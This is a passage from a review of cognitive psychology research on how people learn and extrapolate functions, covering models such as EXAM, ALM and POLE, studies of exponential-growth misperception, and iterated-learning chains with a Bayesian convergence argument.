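Difficulty of learning does little to distinguish these models. The logistic model ranks first when all the functions are pooled and last when the correlations are calculated within each experiment. The pooled correlations also reflect differences between experiments. The polynomial model, for example, had an error of 0.33 on the line in one of Byun's experiments and 0.04 in another, though people did slightly better in the first. The within-experiment correlations are fairer, but they are inflated for every model, because one of the experiments had only two functions and any model that puts two functions in the right order gets a correlation of exactly 1.

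Griffiths and colleagues report correlations between EXAM's extrapolations and those of the 1997 students of 0.999 for the line, 0.997 for the exponential and 0.961 for the quadratic. Only the quadratic is much of a test. A model that continued the line perfectly would also score about 0.999, even though the students' answers fell below the line, because a correlation doesn't measure how far apart two sets of values are.

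The 2005 work also weakens the case against rules. Lucas and colleagues report that the polynomial hybrid did better than the other two hybrids and that its extrapolations agreed with people's, unlike the 1997 polynomial's. The most likely reason is the curvature penalty, which pulls a fitted curve towards a straight line. Lucas and colleagues describe people's average extrapolations of the quadratic as lying between the true curve and the straight continuation, where a penalised polynomial's would also lie. A model can therefore reproduce the human pattern either by storing points and adding a straight-line rule, or by learning a rule with a strong bias towards straight lines. It is hard to distinguish these two mechanisms using averages from one experiment.

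Gorman ran a stricter test by fitting the models to one person at a time, using data from 156 people who had to produce movements at a target speed. Some practised with one band of speeds and others with three, and everyone was then tested on six. With the models fitted only to each person's training data, as in 1997, EXAM predicted the test answers of the one-band group much better than ALM did, with an average error of 273 against 468. But EXAM needs two points to get a slope, so Gorman had to assume that these people already knew that zero goes with zero. For the three-band group, whose training gave them a slope to learn, EXAM had no advantage, with an error of 298 against 291. EXAM predicted this group better than ALM only when the fit included their test answers.

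## From 1975: how the meaning of the quantities changes extrapolation

Gorman had to assume that people already knew that zero goes with zero, which no training trial had shown them. People use a good deal of such knowledge when they forecast, and what they use depends on what the numbers measure. DeLosh and colleagues tried to exclude this knowledge by inventing Substance X. Other psychologists asked for forecasts of pollution, prices and bush fires, where people could draw on what they already knew.

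### Forecasts of exponential growth

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people a pollution index for five successive years and asked them to estimate intuitively its value some years later. One such series is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, and if that growth continues for five more years, the index reaches 22,026. People's estimates fell far short.

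In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the estimates with a short formula. For a series y = e^(bx), which grows by a factor of e^b every year, people continue as though the yearly factor were αe^(βb). Here β is the share of the exponent that they take into account, and α is a boost that doesn't depend on how fast the series grows. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above b is 1, so with β = 0.20 and α = 1 the index grows by 22 per cent a year instead of 172 per cent, and the forecast is about 400. With β = 0.04 it is about 180. A straight line through the last two points reaches 613, which is more accurate than either forecast.

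The better forecasters in 1975 differed from the others only in having a larger α. Timmers and Wagenaar take this to mean that these forecasters chose larger numbers overall, without seeing the growth any more accurately. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that longer series didn't improve people's forecasts.

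Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the original study seriously flawed and uses it as a reminder that experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth too. But there is other evidence that people underestimate it. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extrapolate trends in scatterplots. Participants extrapolated straight trends precisely but often went too low on exponential ones.

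### The same growth as a falling series

Any growing quantity can also be expressed as a shrinking one. More people per square mile means fewer square miles per person, and rising prices mean that a dollar buys less petrol. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each and instructions not to use formal mathematics. One group predicted the value for 1980 and did much better than people with rising series had. Their median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were about right.

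A series that starts at 25,000 in 1971 with b = −0.9 loses about 59 per cent a year. It stands at 683 in 1975, and the correct value for 1980 is 7.6. The formula with the median student's values gives about 24, roughly three times too high. For a series that rises at the same rate, a β of 0.20 gives a forecast 37 times too low. So someone who forecast both people per square mile and square miles per person would make contradictory forecasts for the same population.

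EXAM can't produce the good answers. If a falling series ends 1,097, 403, its rule extends the last slope for five years to about −3,100, but the true value is 3. The students erred the other way, expecting a slower fall than the true one. They presumably knew that an index of this kind can't go below zero. Timmers and Wagenaar think this limit helped them, because it left only a narrow range of possible answers below the last figure.

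With graphs, the results do look like straight-line extrapolation. Each of 27 students judged 72 graphs, each showing a rising curve and a falling curve that would reach the top and bottom edges at the same moment. In 67 per cent of the judgments, the student expected the curve that was flattening out to arrive before the one that was getting steeper. Continuing both curves in straight lines would lead to the same mistake.

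### Whether the low forecasts were wrong

Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected that nobody had told Wagenaar's participants what rule produced the figures. Without the rule, an exponential continuation is no more justified than the one people gave. This is a general problem with judging people's answers against the hidden function, and it is fairly serious here because people had reasons to expect something else. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?*, point out that many real trends that look exponential are the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off, so it can be reasonable to assume that growth will slow. A pollution index that rises from 3 to 22,026 in nine years is also hard to believe. Timmers and Wagenaar seem to have seen the problem, since they first asked students to suppose that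 nothing would stop the trend.

In an experiment by Keren, which Jones reanalysed, people underestimated growth even though they were told its rate. Keren told people in Canada that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, that inflation was 70 per cent a year, and that they should assume the same rate from then on. Keren then asked what the object would cost in 13 years. The correct answer is $2,971.40, but the median estimate was $20.70.

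Keren explained this with the same kind of formula, in which people use the right equation with the wrong values. Jones thought this very unlikely, because to get $20.70 from the equation, a person has to replace the $3.00 with $5.73 and the 13 years with 2.43, although the experimenter had just supplied the correct values. Jones proposed instead that people see the prices as a quadratic curve. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40, which is still more than double the median but much closer than $2,971.40. This proposal can't fully explain how people extrapolate exponential series in general, though. A quadratic fitted to the five falling figures 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 turns upwards and reaches about 71,000 by 1980, and it's hard to imagine anyone forecasting that.

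People had the rule but couldn't carry it out, which is a different failure from guessing the wrong rule. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its rate. Prices that rise by 70 per cent a year double about every 16 months, so 13 years is about ten doublings, and most people can double 3 ten times and get 3,072.

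The intended answer is $2,971.40. A network trained to imitate the Canadians would learn to get compound growth wrong, so matching the average person is a bad goal here.

Keren then gave similar problems to people in Israel, who had lived through years of high inflation. They also guessed too low, but by significantly less. Jones had predicted that the Canadians' estimates would lie below the quadratic and the Israelis' above it, because Israelis had learned how fast prices can climb. In Jones's analysis, every estimate fit this prediction. People's estimates can therefore fall on either side of the quadratic, depending on their history.

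Fansher and colleagues collected forecasts of real exponential growth while it was happening. On 28 March 2020 they showed Americans the total number of COVID-19 cases in the country at five points over the preceding weeks, and asked for the totals 3, 6 and 9 days ahead. Over three experiments, people who saw the figures in a table forecast more accurately than people who saw a line graph, though the graph group was more confident. The accuracy result agrees with the much lower β for graphs in 1975.

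They had to leave out 400 of the 1,198 recruits in the first experiment because their forecasts were lower than the current total, and a running total can't go down. Most of these forecasts were below 1,000 cases. Some of these people may have been forecasting new cases, for which a low number would be sensible. Others may not have been trying, since the whole survey paid a dollar.

### Stories that fit the function and stories that don't

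Unlike the experiments with Substance X, none of these studies had people learn a relation by trial and error. Studies that did this and varied the story found that the story affects learning as well as forecasting. For example, most people expect the price of merchandise to rise with its quality, so the labels "price" and "quality" fit a training function that is a rising line and contradict one that is a falling line. Busemeyer and colleagues conclude from several such studies that people do best with labels that fit the function and worst with labels that contradict it. Even with contradictory labels, people gradually learn the relation they see.

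In the second of Byun's four experiments, the effect of people's prior knowledge on training depended on the form of the function. The third repeated this and added a test outside the training range, where people fell back on their prior knowledge even though they had learned the function very well.

The training data give people little reason to abandon their prior beliefs about prices outside the training range. Someone who has learned that quality falls as the price goes from $30 to $70 has learned nothing directly about things that cost $100. What they believed about expensive things before the experiment is still the best evidence they have, unless they think the falling trend applies to prices in general.

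ALM also drifts back to its prior training, but the experimenter has to supply different training for every story. Byun judged that none of the major models of the time adequately explained how prior knowledge affects extrapolation. The fourth experiment was also hard to reconcile with ALM, because Byun found that people's hypotheses changed abruptly from one trial to the next, whereas ALM changes its weights gradually. Byun thought the most promising approach was to extend a model in which rules compete.

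Later modellers mostly set the problem aside. Lucas and colleagues tested their model only on experiments without informative cover stories, because these are easier to compare with one another. That's reasonable, but passing such tests shows only that a model extrapolates as people do when they know almost nothing about the quantities.

### One fire, two predictions

In Byun's experiments, the story added knowledge to the data. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) found a case in which a label changed people's predictions when it shouldn't have. In two experiments, they asked expert firefighters to predict how bush fires would spread. Scientists understand the physics of this fairly well, and the experts were usually accurate. But the experts made different predictions about the same fire depending on whether it was described as a fire to bring under control or as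 a back burn, a fire that crews light on purpose to limit the damage from another one.

Lucas and colleagues describe firefighters as having two separate relations between wind speed, the slope of the ground and the speed of the fire, and using one or the other depending on how the fire is labelled. (They credit the finding to a 2002 paper by Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang, but that paper tested non-experts in a function-learning task.) Wind and slope affect a fire in the same way whatever its purpose, so at least one of the two predictions for the same fire must be wrong. Firefighters may have learned two relations because crews choose when and where to light a back burn, so they saw the two kinds of fire in different conditions and had no occasion to compare them.

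Labels can split a relation in the laboratory too, though not for everyone. Yang and Lee, in *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, had people learn to forecast the position of a target that moved up and down as a sine function of the trial number. For one group a context cue went with the movement in a systematic way, and for the other it appeared at random. Both groups learned well. In the tests afterwards, some people in the first group let the cue direct their forecasts, while others ignored it, as did everyone in the second group. (People can also learn several overlapping relations without any label to separate them.)

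### The intended answer with and without a label

The same three pairs, 1 and 2, 2 and 4, and 3 and 6, can sensibly be extrapolated in different ways depending on what the numbers measure. If they are people and their shoes, the output at 6 is 12. If they are hours in a car park and dollars on the ticket, it may well be 10, because many car parks have a daily maximum.

A network that receives only the numbers has to answer both questions the same way. If a researcher scores it against people who read the label, the network loses points for lacking that information, and the score is a poor measure of its inductive bias. The researcher can fix this by withholding the label from the people or by giving it to the network, which is now possible with language models because they can take a description of the data along with the numbers.

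Without a label, people still start by expecting a rising straight line, so the "neutral" condition measures a belief too. A label doesn't fully determine what people expect either, because Keren's Canadians and Israelis gave different answers to the same kind of question about prices. A researcher who claims that a network extrapolates as people do has to specify which people, and what they thought the numbers represented.

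## 2004 to 2021: departures from straight-line extrapolation and differences between people

People don't always extrapolate as EXAM predicts, even when the quantities have no real-world meaning. EXAM's straight-line rule matched the average student fairly well in 1997. From 2004 on, psychologists described people who continued a wave, people who seemed to base their answers on several lines at once, and people who kept to the outputs they had learned.

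### Continuing a wave

Byun's participants had more trouble with cyclic functions than with any other kind. Bott and Heit (2004) asked whether people who learn one can extrapolate it. They used a periodic function, which repeats the same rise and fall at regular intervals, and tested extrapolation several times during the experiment instead of once at the end. According to Said and Fischer, participants extrapolated surprisingly accurately compared with people in other studies.

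An invented example shows why EXAM can't do this. Suppose the output cycles between 10 and 90 every 40 units of input, and training covers inputs from 0 to 100. At 100 the output is 50 and falling by about 6.3 per unit. At 130 the true output is 90, but EXAM continues the fall in a straight line and reaches −138, while ALM stays at 50. To predict 90, a person has to use the output at an input of 90, one full cycle earlier. A model that relies on the nearest examples ignores that input because it is 40 units away.

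Bott and Heit suggested that people in other experiments extrapolated less accurately because they never learned the rule. This may be true, but a person could also continue a wave without a formula, by remembering the answers from one cycle earlier and repeating them. In *Nonmonotonic function learning as similarity construction*, Kalish (2009) points out that it is unclear what people learn about functions that change direction, and that theories with different assumptions about what people store can predict similar answers.

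### Several lines at once

The firefighters who made two predictions for the same fire could use a label to choose between them. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning, where a person keeps separate pieces of knowledge that may contradict each other. In *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke proposed that people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex, and built a model called POLE on this idea.

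POLE starts with a set of straight lines, each with a fixed slope and intercept. It links inputs to these lines, whereas ALM links inputs to outputs. A new input x activates the trained inputs near it, which give each line k a probability pₖ(x) that is higher if the line was accurate there. The model picks one line according to these probabilities and responds with bₖx + cₖ, where bₖ is the line's slope and cₖ its intercept. Feedback strengthens the lines that came close to the correct output, so the model can use different lines in different regions of the input. Outside the training range, it usually continues the line that worked at the edge, much as EXAM does.

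Suppose the training inputs are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The output equals the input at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and equals 100 minus the input at the other four. A zigzag through all nine points gives 45 at an input of 75, halfway between the outputs at 70 and 80. POLE is about equally likely to use either of the two straight lines there, so its output is 75 about half the time, 25 about half the time, and hardly ever 45.

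Kalish and colleagues therefore predicted that a person who gets the same question repeatedly will give answers that fall into separate clusters. Their three experiments supported this. Lucas and colleagues describe participants who answered as if several overlapping lines held at once, even though they had no label to go by and a single curve could explain the training data. A rule model can't produce this pattern, because a rule has only one answer for each input. (A mixture of Gaussian processes, which Lucas and colleagues developed later, can.)

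In a direct comparison, EXAM predicted people's answers to new inputs better than POLE did, although POLE generally fitted their training answers better. Researchers trained people on two straight segments with opposite slopes, fitted both models to each person's training answers, and then used the models to predict that person's answers to new inputs. In one experiment, people saw many examples from one segment and few from the other. In the second, they saw equal numbers of examples from each, with a wide gap between the segments. EXAM predicted the new answers better even in the second experiment, where two obvious lines should have suited POLE.

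*Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts* recounts how modellers had concluded from knowledge partitioning that people combine several simple functions and that these functions are always lines. The first conclusion could be true without the second. Bott and Heit's participants are a problem for the second because they continued a wave, and a line that fits a wave at the edge of the training range cannot follow it far.

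### A pull towards zero

In the 1997 experiment, students who learned the line y = 2.2x + 30 answered too low at both ends. Kwantes and Neal (2006) studied this underestimation in three experiments and found it reliable only for inputs between zero and the bottom of the training range. Neither EXAM nor POLE predicted this, but both could with minor changes. The explanation is that people expect a line to pass through the origin.

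On the 1997 line, the lowest training input was 30, with an output of 96. Someone who draws a straight line from that point to the origin answers 32 for an input of 10, but the correct output is 52. The origin doesn't affect answers for inputs above the training range, because the nearest remembered points are all at the top of that range.

A rival explanation is that people revert to y = x, the relation on which Busemeyer and colleagues trained ALM before the experiment. Their answers would then be too low at both low and high inputs, since y = x gives 10 at an input of 10 and 100 at an input of 100, where the true value is 250. Kwantes and Neal found no reliable underestimation at high inputs, which favours the explanation that people rely on the origin. Brown and Lacroix (2017) later varied the intercept of the true function and also found that people rely on the origin.

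This expectation is sensible for many real quantities. For example, someone who works no hours earns no pay. A network that continued the 1997 line exactly would output 30 at an input of zero, which matches the true function but differs from people's answers in a predictable direction.

### People who remember examples and people who find a rule

Some of the students who learned the hump in 1997 did not extrapolate it. Later researchers used a V-shaped function to sort people into those who extrapolate and those who don't. In *Individual Differences in Extrapolation of Function Learning*, Trumpower (2005) had eleven psychology students learn how much of one invented element an organism releases when it absorbs another. The output was 230 − 2.2x for inputs below 100 and 2.2x − 210 for inputs above it. In 200 training trials the inputs ran from 81 to 119, so the output never went above 52.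 The students then answered 30 questions about inputs outside that range, without feedback. Their average errors ran from 12.87 to 53.80. Earlier studies had used 30 as the cut-off between people who had abstracted the function and those who hadn't.

Trumpower also gave the students four matrix puzzles, which involve working out the missing part of a pattern, and a well-known problem about destroying a tumour with rays that also damage healthy tissue. Before the tumour problem, they had read two stories with an analogous solution. The two scores together accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in extrapolation error. Students who did better on the matrices extrapolated better, but those who did better on the tumour problem extrapolated worse. Trumpower suggests that recalling one similar story is enough to solve the tumour problem, while the matrices and the extrapolation require people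 to compare several pieces of information. With so few people and two predictors, a fit this close could easily be due to chance.

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues argued in *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (2014) that such differences are stable. In their account, exemplar learners concentrate on individual examples and their answers, while rule learners try to find what the examples have in common. The researchers sorted people by how they extrapolated a V-shaped function, then gave them quite different tasks. Fadler's *Individual Differences in Function Learning* (2012), from the same laboratory, described these studies before they were published.

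In one task, people learned to sort invented animals into two categories. They then saw near-copies of the training animals, each with one feature changed. The change moved half of the near-copies into the other category. Exemplar learners who had done well in training tended to wrongly put these animals in the same category as the originals. Rule learners did about equally well on both kinds of near-copy.

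People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, were more likely to be rule learners than exemplar learners. The two groups scored similarly on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, so general intelligence doesn't seem to explain the difference. Higher Raven's scores went with faster learning among the rule learners but not among the exemplar learners.

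Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In Fadler's first experiment, rule learners answered questions about reading passages better than exemplar learners did, but the second experiment did not replicate this. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025) was a broader test, with five learning tasks and three working-memory tasks. The strategies were also stable in that study, but independent of working memory.

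The V is a weak test of whether someone has learned a rule, because its arms are straight. Someone who remembers only that 110 goes with 32 and 119 with 51.8 can extend the line through those two points and correctly answer 98 at an input of 140. EXAM would do the same. So the test separates people who continue a trend from people who don't, but some of those who continue it may have stored only examples.

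### Knowing a rule without using it

Said and Fischer used functions for which a straight line gives the wrong answer. In their first experiment, 511 people recruited online typed guesses for the number of bacteria in a culture. The first of three cultures followed

y = 1500 − e^(0.045(x + 50) + 2),

a curve that falls faster and faster. People got feedback at eight time points, from 5 to 40, and then predicted five more, from 45 to 65. At 65 the true number is 194. A straight line through the last two learned points gives 649, and repeating the last learned number gives 1,076.

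Said and Fischer counted people as rule-based extrapolators only if their error was clearly smaller than that of the straight line. Fewer than 20 per cent qualified. The same people also chose which of six graphs best showed how the culture developed. Two graphs showed a falling line, two a falling exponential and two a hump. For the first culture, 67 per cent of the straight-line group and 54 per cent of those whose extrapolations were flat chose an exponential.

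Guessing among the three shapes would be right 33 per cent of the time. If everyone who didn't know the shape guessed at random, then about half of the straight-line group and 30 per cent of the flat group knew it. These estimates may be too high, because the graphs included the trained time points, and a person who had only memorised numbers could have found the right graph by checking them against it. Across all three cultures, 65 per cent of the accurate extrapolators and 61 per cent of the straight-line group chose the right shape, so the choice did little to distinguish these groups.

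The second experiment, with 660 people, replaced the choice of graphs with drawing. One group typed numbers as before, and another drew the rest of the curve by clicking on a grid. Said and Fischer judged from the accuracy of the extrapolations that 19 per cent of the people who typed had learned the rule for the first culture and 17 per cent the rule for the second, compared with 50 and 57 per cent of the people who drew.

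Much of this gap depends on the criterion. One criterion for drawings required only that the curve fall more steeply over the whole stretch than over its first step. Requiring the slope to steepen at every point gave 20 and 29 per cent. When Said and Fischer scored the drawings for accuracy, as they had the typed numbers, 45 per cent passed for the first culture but only 16 per cent for the second. So drawing helped with the first culture, but the looser criterion explains the whole difference for the second. Said and Fischer also dropped 67 of the 232 people in the drawing group for clicking in the wrong places or order, which may have removed careless people from that group alone.

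People who typed numbers but could see all the earlier values on one page did no better than the rest, so forgetting the data probably did not limit their accuracy. Said and Fischer are right that extrapolation accuracy understates what people have learned, though perhaps by less than their headline figures suggest. This complicates the comparison with networks, because a person who knows that the curve steepens may type a number that is much too high. That person's drawing may be closer than the typed number to what they would judge to be the intended curve.

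### What an average hides

Fadler's figures include a third group, labelled "sine learners", besides the rule and exemplar learners. They presumably took the V for part of a wave and bent their answers back down, much as Bott and Heit's participants would have done with a real wave.

Suppose one person of each kind answers at an input of 140. The rule learner says 98, and the exemplar learner repeats the outermost output, 52. The sine learner reverses the trend at the edge of the training range and says about 14. Their average is 55, so a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people extrapolate flatly, though only one of the three did. Sorting people by the size of their error doesn't help, because the sine learner is off by 84 and would be grouped with the exemplar learners.

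The same doubt applies to EXAM's success with the hump in 1997. Some students followed the true curve closely and answered far below the average at the top of the scale, so others must have answered well above it. EXAM's match to the average therefore doesn't show how many students extrapolated in a straight line.

One person's answers can also vary between rules. Lee, Lovibond and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, studied this in associative learning in *A Mixture of Experts in Associative Generalization*. People learned that an aqua rectangle led to an electric shock and a slightly greener one did not. Some then expected a shock from colours similar to aqua, while others expected it more the bluer the colour was. A model that switches between the two rules fitted the answers better than one that averages them. In function learning, a researcher who asks each question once can't tell whether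 a split in the answers comes from people who disagree or from people who each alternate between two lines. If each person alternates, then even one person has no single intended continuation for a network to match.

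## 2007: chains of learners that reveal which functions people expect

In the experiments so far, people's answers reflected both the function they were taught and the functions they already expected. Iterated learning is a way to remove the influence of the taught function. The experimenter trains one person, tests them without feedback, and uses their answers to train a second person, whose answers train a third, and so on. Only the first person sees the original function. If each person's answers shift a little towards what they expect, the shifts add up along the chain. Kirby introduced the idea in 2001 to model how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

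### Why a chain settles on the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain of Bayesian learners ends up. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing data, the learner multiplies each prior probability by the chance that the hypothesis would produce those data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish assume that each learner then samples a hypothesis, picking it at random according to the posterior, and uses it to produce data for the next person.

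Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "rising line" with a prior of 0.8 and "other" with a prior of 0.2. Under either hypothesis, the data match that hypothesis with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1.

- A learner who sees rising data compares 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and so picks "rising line" with probability 0.72/0.74, or 0.973.
- A learner who sees the other kind compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and so picks "rising line" with probability 0.08/0.26, or 0.308.

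If the chain starts at "other", the next learner picks "rising line" with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.37. This probability rises to 0.57 after two generations, 0.68 after three and 0.797 after nine, approaching the prior of 0.8.

An example with 1,000 such chains shows why it stops there. Suppose 800 learners hold "rising line" and 200 hold "other". The 800 produce 720 rising data sets and 80 of the other kind, while the 200 produce 20 rising data sets and 180 of the other kind. In the next generation, 740 people therefore see rising data, and 97.3 per cent of them, or 720, pick "rising line". The remaining 260 see the other kind, and 30.8 per cent of them, or 80, also pick "rising line". The total is again 800 because learners pick "rising line" with its posterior probability, which is exactly the share of data sets like theirs that came from a teacher who held "rising line".

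The same steps work for any number of hypotheses. Write g for the teacher's hypothesis, h for the learner's and d for the data, and suppose that teachers hold hypotheses in the proportions of the prior. Then

P(learner picks h) = Σ_d P(h|d) Σ_g P(d|g)P(g) = Σ_d P(h|d)P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h)P(h) = P(h).

The inner sum is P(d), the overall probability of the data d. By Bayes' rule, P(h|d)P(d) equals P(d|h)P(h), and the probabilities of all possible data sets under h add up to 1.

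So a chain that has reached the prior stays there, and a chain that starts anywhere else converges to it. In the example, if the current learner holds "rising line" with probability p, the next one holds it with probability 0.374 + 0.532p, so each generation shrinks the distance from the prior probability of 0.8 to about 53 per cent of its previous size. The general case can be shown by comparing the chain with a second one that starts from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, and so is at the prior in every generation. Sooner or later the two chains produce the same data, and from then on we can give them the same random draws so that they stay identical. This doesn't change either chain's own probabilities, so the first chain's probabilities must converge to those of the second, which are the prior.

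This argument fails if the chains can never produce the same data. If there is no noise and the hypotheses never agree, every learner recovers the teacher's hypothesis and the chain stays where it started. Noise also affects what an experimenter sees, because people give answers, not their hypotheses. In the example, the share of rising data sets settles at 74 per cent, a little below the prior of 80 per cent.

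According to Griffiths, the method's main attraction is that the experimenter doesn't have to guess the form of the prior in advance. A fitted model can only reveal biases that the modeller thought to include.

### The 2007 experiment

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tried this with 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. There were four starting conditions, with eight chains of nine people in each. Inputs and outputs ran from 1 to 100, and the first person in a chain learned one of these:

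- a rising line, y = x;
- a falling line, y = 101 − x;
- a U-shaped curve that drops from 100 to 1 and climbs back;
- random pairs.

The input was the width of a blue bar, and people answered by using a slider to set the height of a red bar. A yellow bar then showed the correct height, and anyone more than five units off had to correct their answer before continuing. Each person saw 50 training pairs, once each, which is a quarter of the training that DeLosh and colleagues gave in 1997. They were then tested without feedback on 25 of the trained inputs and 25 new ones. The test inputs and that person's answers became the next person's training pairs, though nobody in the chain knew this.

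By the ninth person, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at a rising line, most of them within a few generations. Lucas and colleagues, who later tested their own model on these chains, describe the end point as a line with slope one and intercept zero. The chains that began with y = x kept it. The random condition gives the strongest evidence that people expect a rising line, because the first person had no pattern to learn and the line had to come from the people in the chain.

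Falling lines took longer to disappear. All eight chains that started with one passed it on at least once, and three others (two random, one U-shaped) produced a falling line for a while without having started with one. At the end, two of the chains that started with a falling line still had it, one random chain had arrived at one, and one chain had not settled on anything. Griffiths counts all four as falling lines. Lucas and colleagues take the survival of falling lines as a sign that people find them plausible. They also point out that some people in the middle of a chain treated noisy data as overlapping rising and falling lines, much like the 2004 participants who seemed to use several lines at once.

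If people sample, the counts give a very rough estimate of the prior, with nearly nine tenths on rising lines and most of the rest on falling ones. The experimenters wrote that they would need far more data to confirm that the chains had converged, and the example above suggests why. If each hypothesis produces its own kind of data with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, a chain that starts at "other" has only a 0.34 probability of being at "rising line" after nine generations, even though the prior is still 0.8. So a falling line may last because people expect it, or because it is easy to pass on accurately.

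The slope of one is also less certain than the direction. The experimenters measured each person's answers by their correlation with y = x, which is the same for every rising straight line, so the slope and intercept can only be judged from the plotted answers. People may have copied the length of the blue bar. The widest blue bar was 30 centimetres and the tallest red bar was 25, so someone who made the bars equally long would answer y = 1.2x until the slider reached its limit, which looks a lot like y = x. Copying could also explain the advantage of rising lines in Björkman's 1965 study. The pull towards zero that Kwantes and Neal found may have played a part in the 2007 results too.

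The training inputs covered the whole scale, so nobody in this experiment extrapolated, and it bears on extrapolation only indirectly. If the learners' responses still form a rising line once the original data no longer influence them, people presumably also expect a rising line where they have no data.

### Whether people sample

The convergence proof assumes that learners sample hypotheses. A learner who wants to be right as often as possible might instead always choose the most probable one. In the two-hypothesis example, this learner picks "rising line" after rising data and "other" after the other kind. The chain then switches with probability 0.1 in either direction and spends half its time at each hypothesis. This happens for any prior between 0.1 and 0.9, so the chain doesn't show how strong the preference is. With a prior of 0.95 on "rising line", the learner picks it whatever the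 data are, and the chain never leaves it.

When learners choose the most probable hypothesis, a chain of them can also exaggerate their prior preferences. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, simulated a miniature language with four meanings, each belonging to one of four classes. Their learners slightly preferred regular languages. Each of the four completely regular languages had a prior probability of 0.0058, against 0.0034 for a completely irregular one. In chains of learners who chose the most probable hypothesis, each regular language reached a probability of 0.145 when learners saw ten examples and 0.209 when they saw three. With three examples, the four regular languages together had a probability of about 84 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under the prior. An experimenter who took the 84 per cent for the prior would greatly overestimate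 the learners' bias.

Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews the models that followed and finds that in most of them the prior influences the outcome but doesn't match it. Kirby concludes that researchers can't simply infer learners' biases from the languages people speak. The same caution applies to inferring biases from the functions that chains of learners produce.

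Griffiths and Kalish had defended sampling by arguing that people often do something similar. In many experiments people match probabilities, choosing an option about as often as it is correct instead of always choosing the most likely one. They also argued that even if learners choose the best hypothesis, the chain should still centre roughly on the hypotheses with the highest prior. On that view, the 2007 result is good evidence that people favour rising lines, but not of how strongly they do.

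There is some support from a task where people's biases were already known. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish applied the method to categories. The answers from one trial determined what the same person or another person saw next. According to Griffiths, the categories that people find easiest to learn quickly came to dominate. This again confirms the ranking, since both kinds of learner would produce it.

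The two accounts predict different effects of changing the number of examples. If people sample hypotheses, showing each person 10 pairs instead of 50 should speed up the drift but not change the end point. If they choose the best hypothesis, the end point should change too. The 2007 experiment used 50 pairs throughout, so it can't distinguish the two accounts.

### Errors of memory and response

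Fifty pairs seen once each are hard to remember, so some of the drift may come from forgetting. Badham, Atkin and Castro (2019), in *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall*, point out that a chain of learners can favour whatever is easiest to take in, regardless of what people would guess when their memory fails. To study the guesses separately, they looked at a single generation. People saw a four-by-four grid with eight black squares for a second and a half and then rebuilt it. Their mistakes resembled one another more than chance would predict, so recall is biased even before a chain filters the material.

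Selective forgetting could explain why the U-shaped curve vanished. It can't fully explain the chains that began with random pairs. Forgetting some of those pairs wouldn't leave a person with any particular pattern, yet the answers still came to increase with the input.

Griffiths and Kalish answer the memory objection by counting memory limits as part of the prior. They define the prior as everything that affects how easily a learner comes to hold a hypothesis, so it need not be innate or even a belief. The theorem then still holds, but a "prior" in this sense may not match the function a person would call likely. For example, someone's responses could drift to a straight line over 50 trials, even though they would see at once that the points form a U if the points were plotted on paper.

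A drawing experiment by Tamariz and Kirby suggests that this matters. As Kirby describes it, each person copied the previous person's abstract drawing. When that drawing disappeared before they started, the copies became steadily simpler down the chain. When it stayed in view, the copies still changed but remained as complex as at the start.

Random errors in responding are less of a worry. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) analyse chains that pass on a single quantity, such as the length of an arrowhead. On average, each generation closes a fraction σ²/(σ² + δ²) of the gap between the quantity and the prior mean, where σ² is the variance of the noise in transmission and δ² is the variance of the prior. If the two variances are equal, that fraction is half. More noise therefore makes the chain drift faster, but still towards the prior mean.

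Systematic errors are different, because Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners know how the previous person's answers arise from a hypothesis, errors included. Suppose each generation closes a fifth of the gap to the prior average, but people also set the slider two units too low and no one allows for it. The chain then settles ten units below the prior average, where the two effects cancel. A small bias in setting the slider can therefore look like a substantial belief about functions. The 2007 procedure counted any training answer within five units as correct, so training would have done little to correct this bias.

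The proof also assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior, which is doubtful given the differences between rule learners and exemplar learners. If half the people pass on the pairs they saw unchanged, the end point depends only on the other half. Chains can then always end at a rising line even though only half the people in them prefer one.

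## 2008 to 2015: Gaussian processes unite rules and similarity

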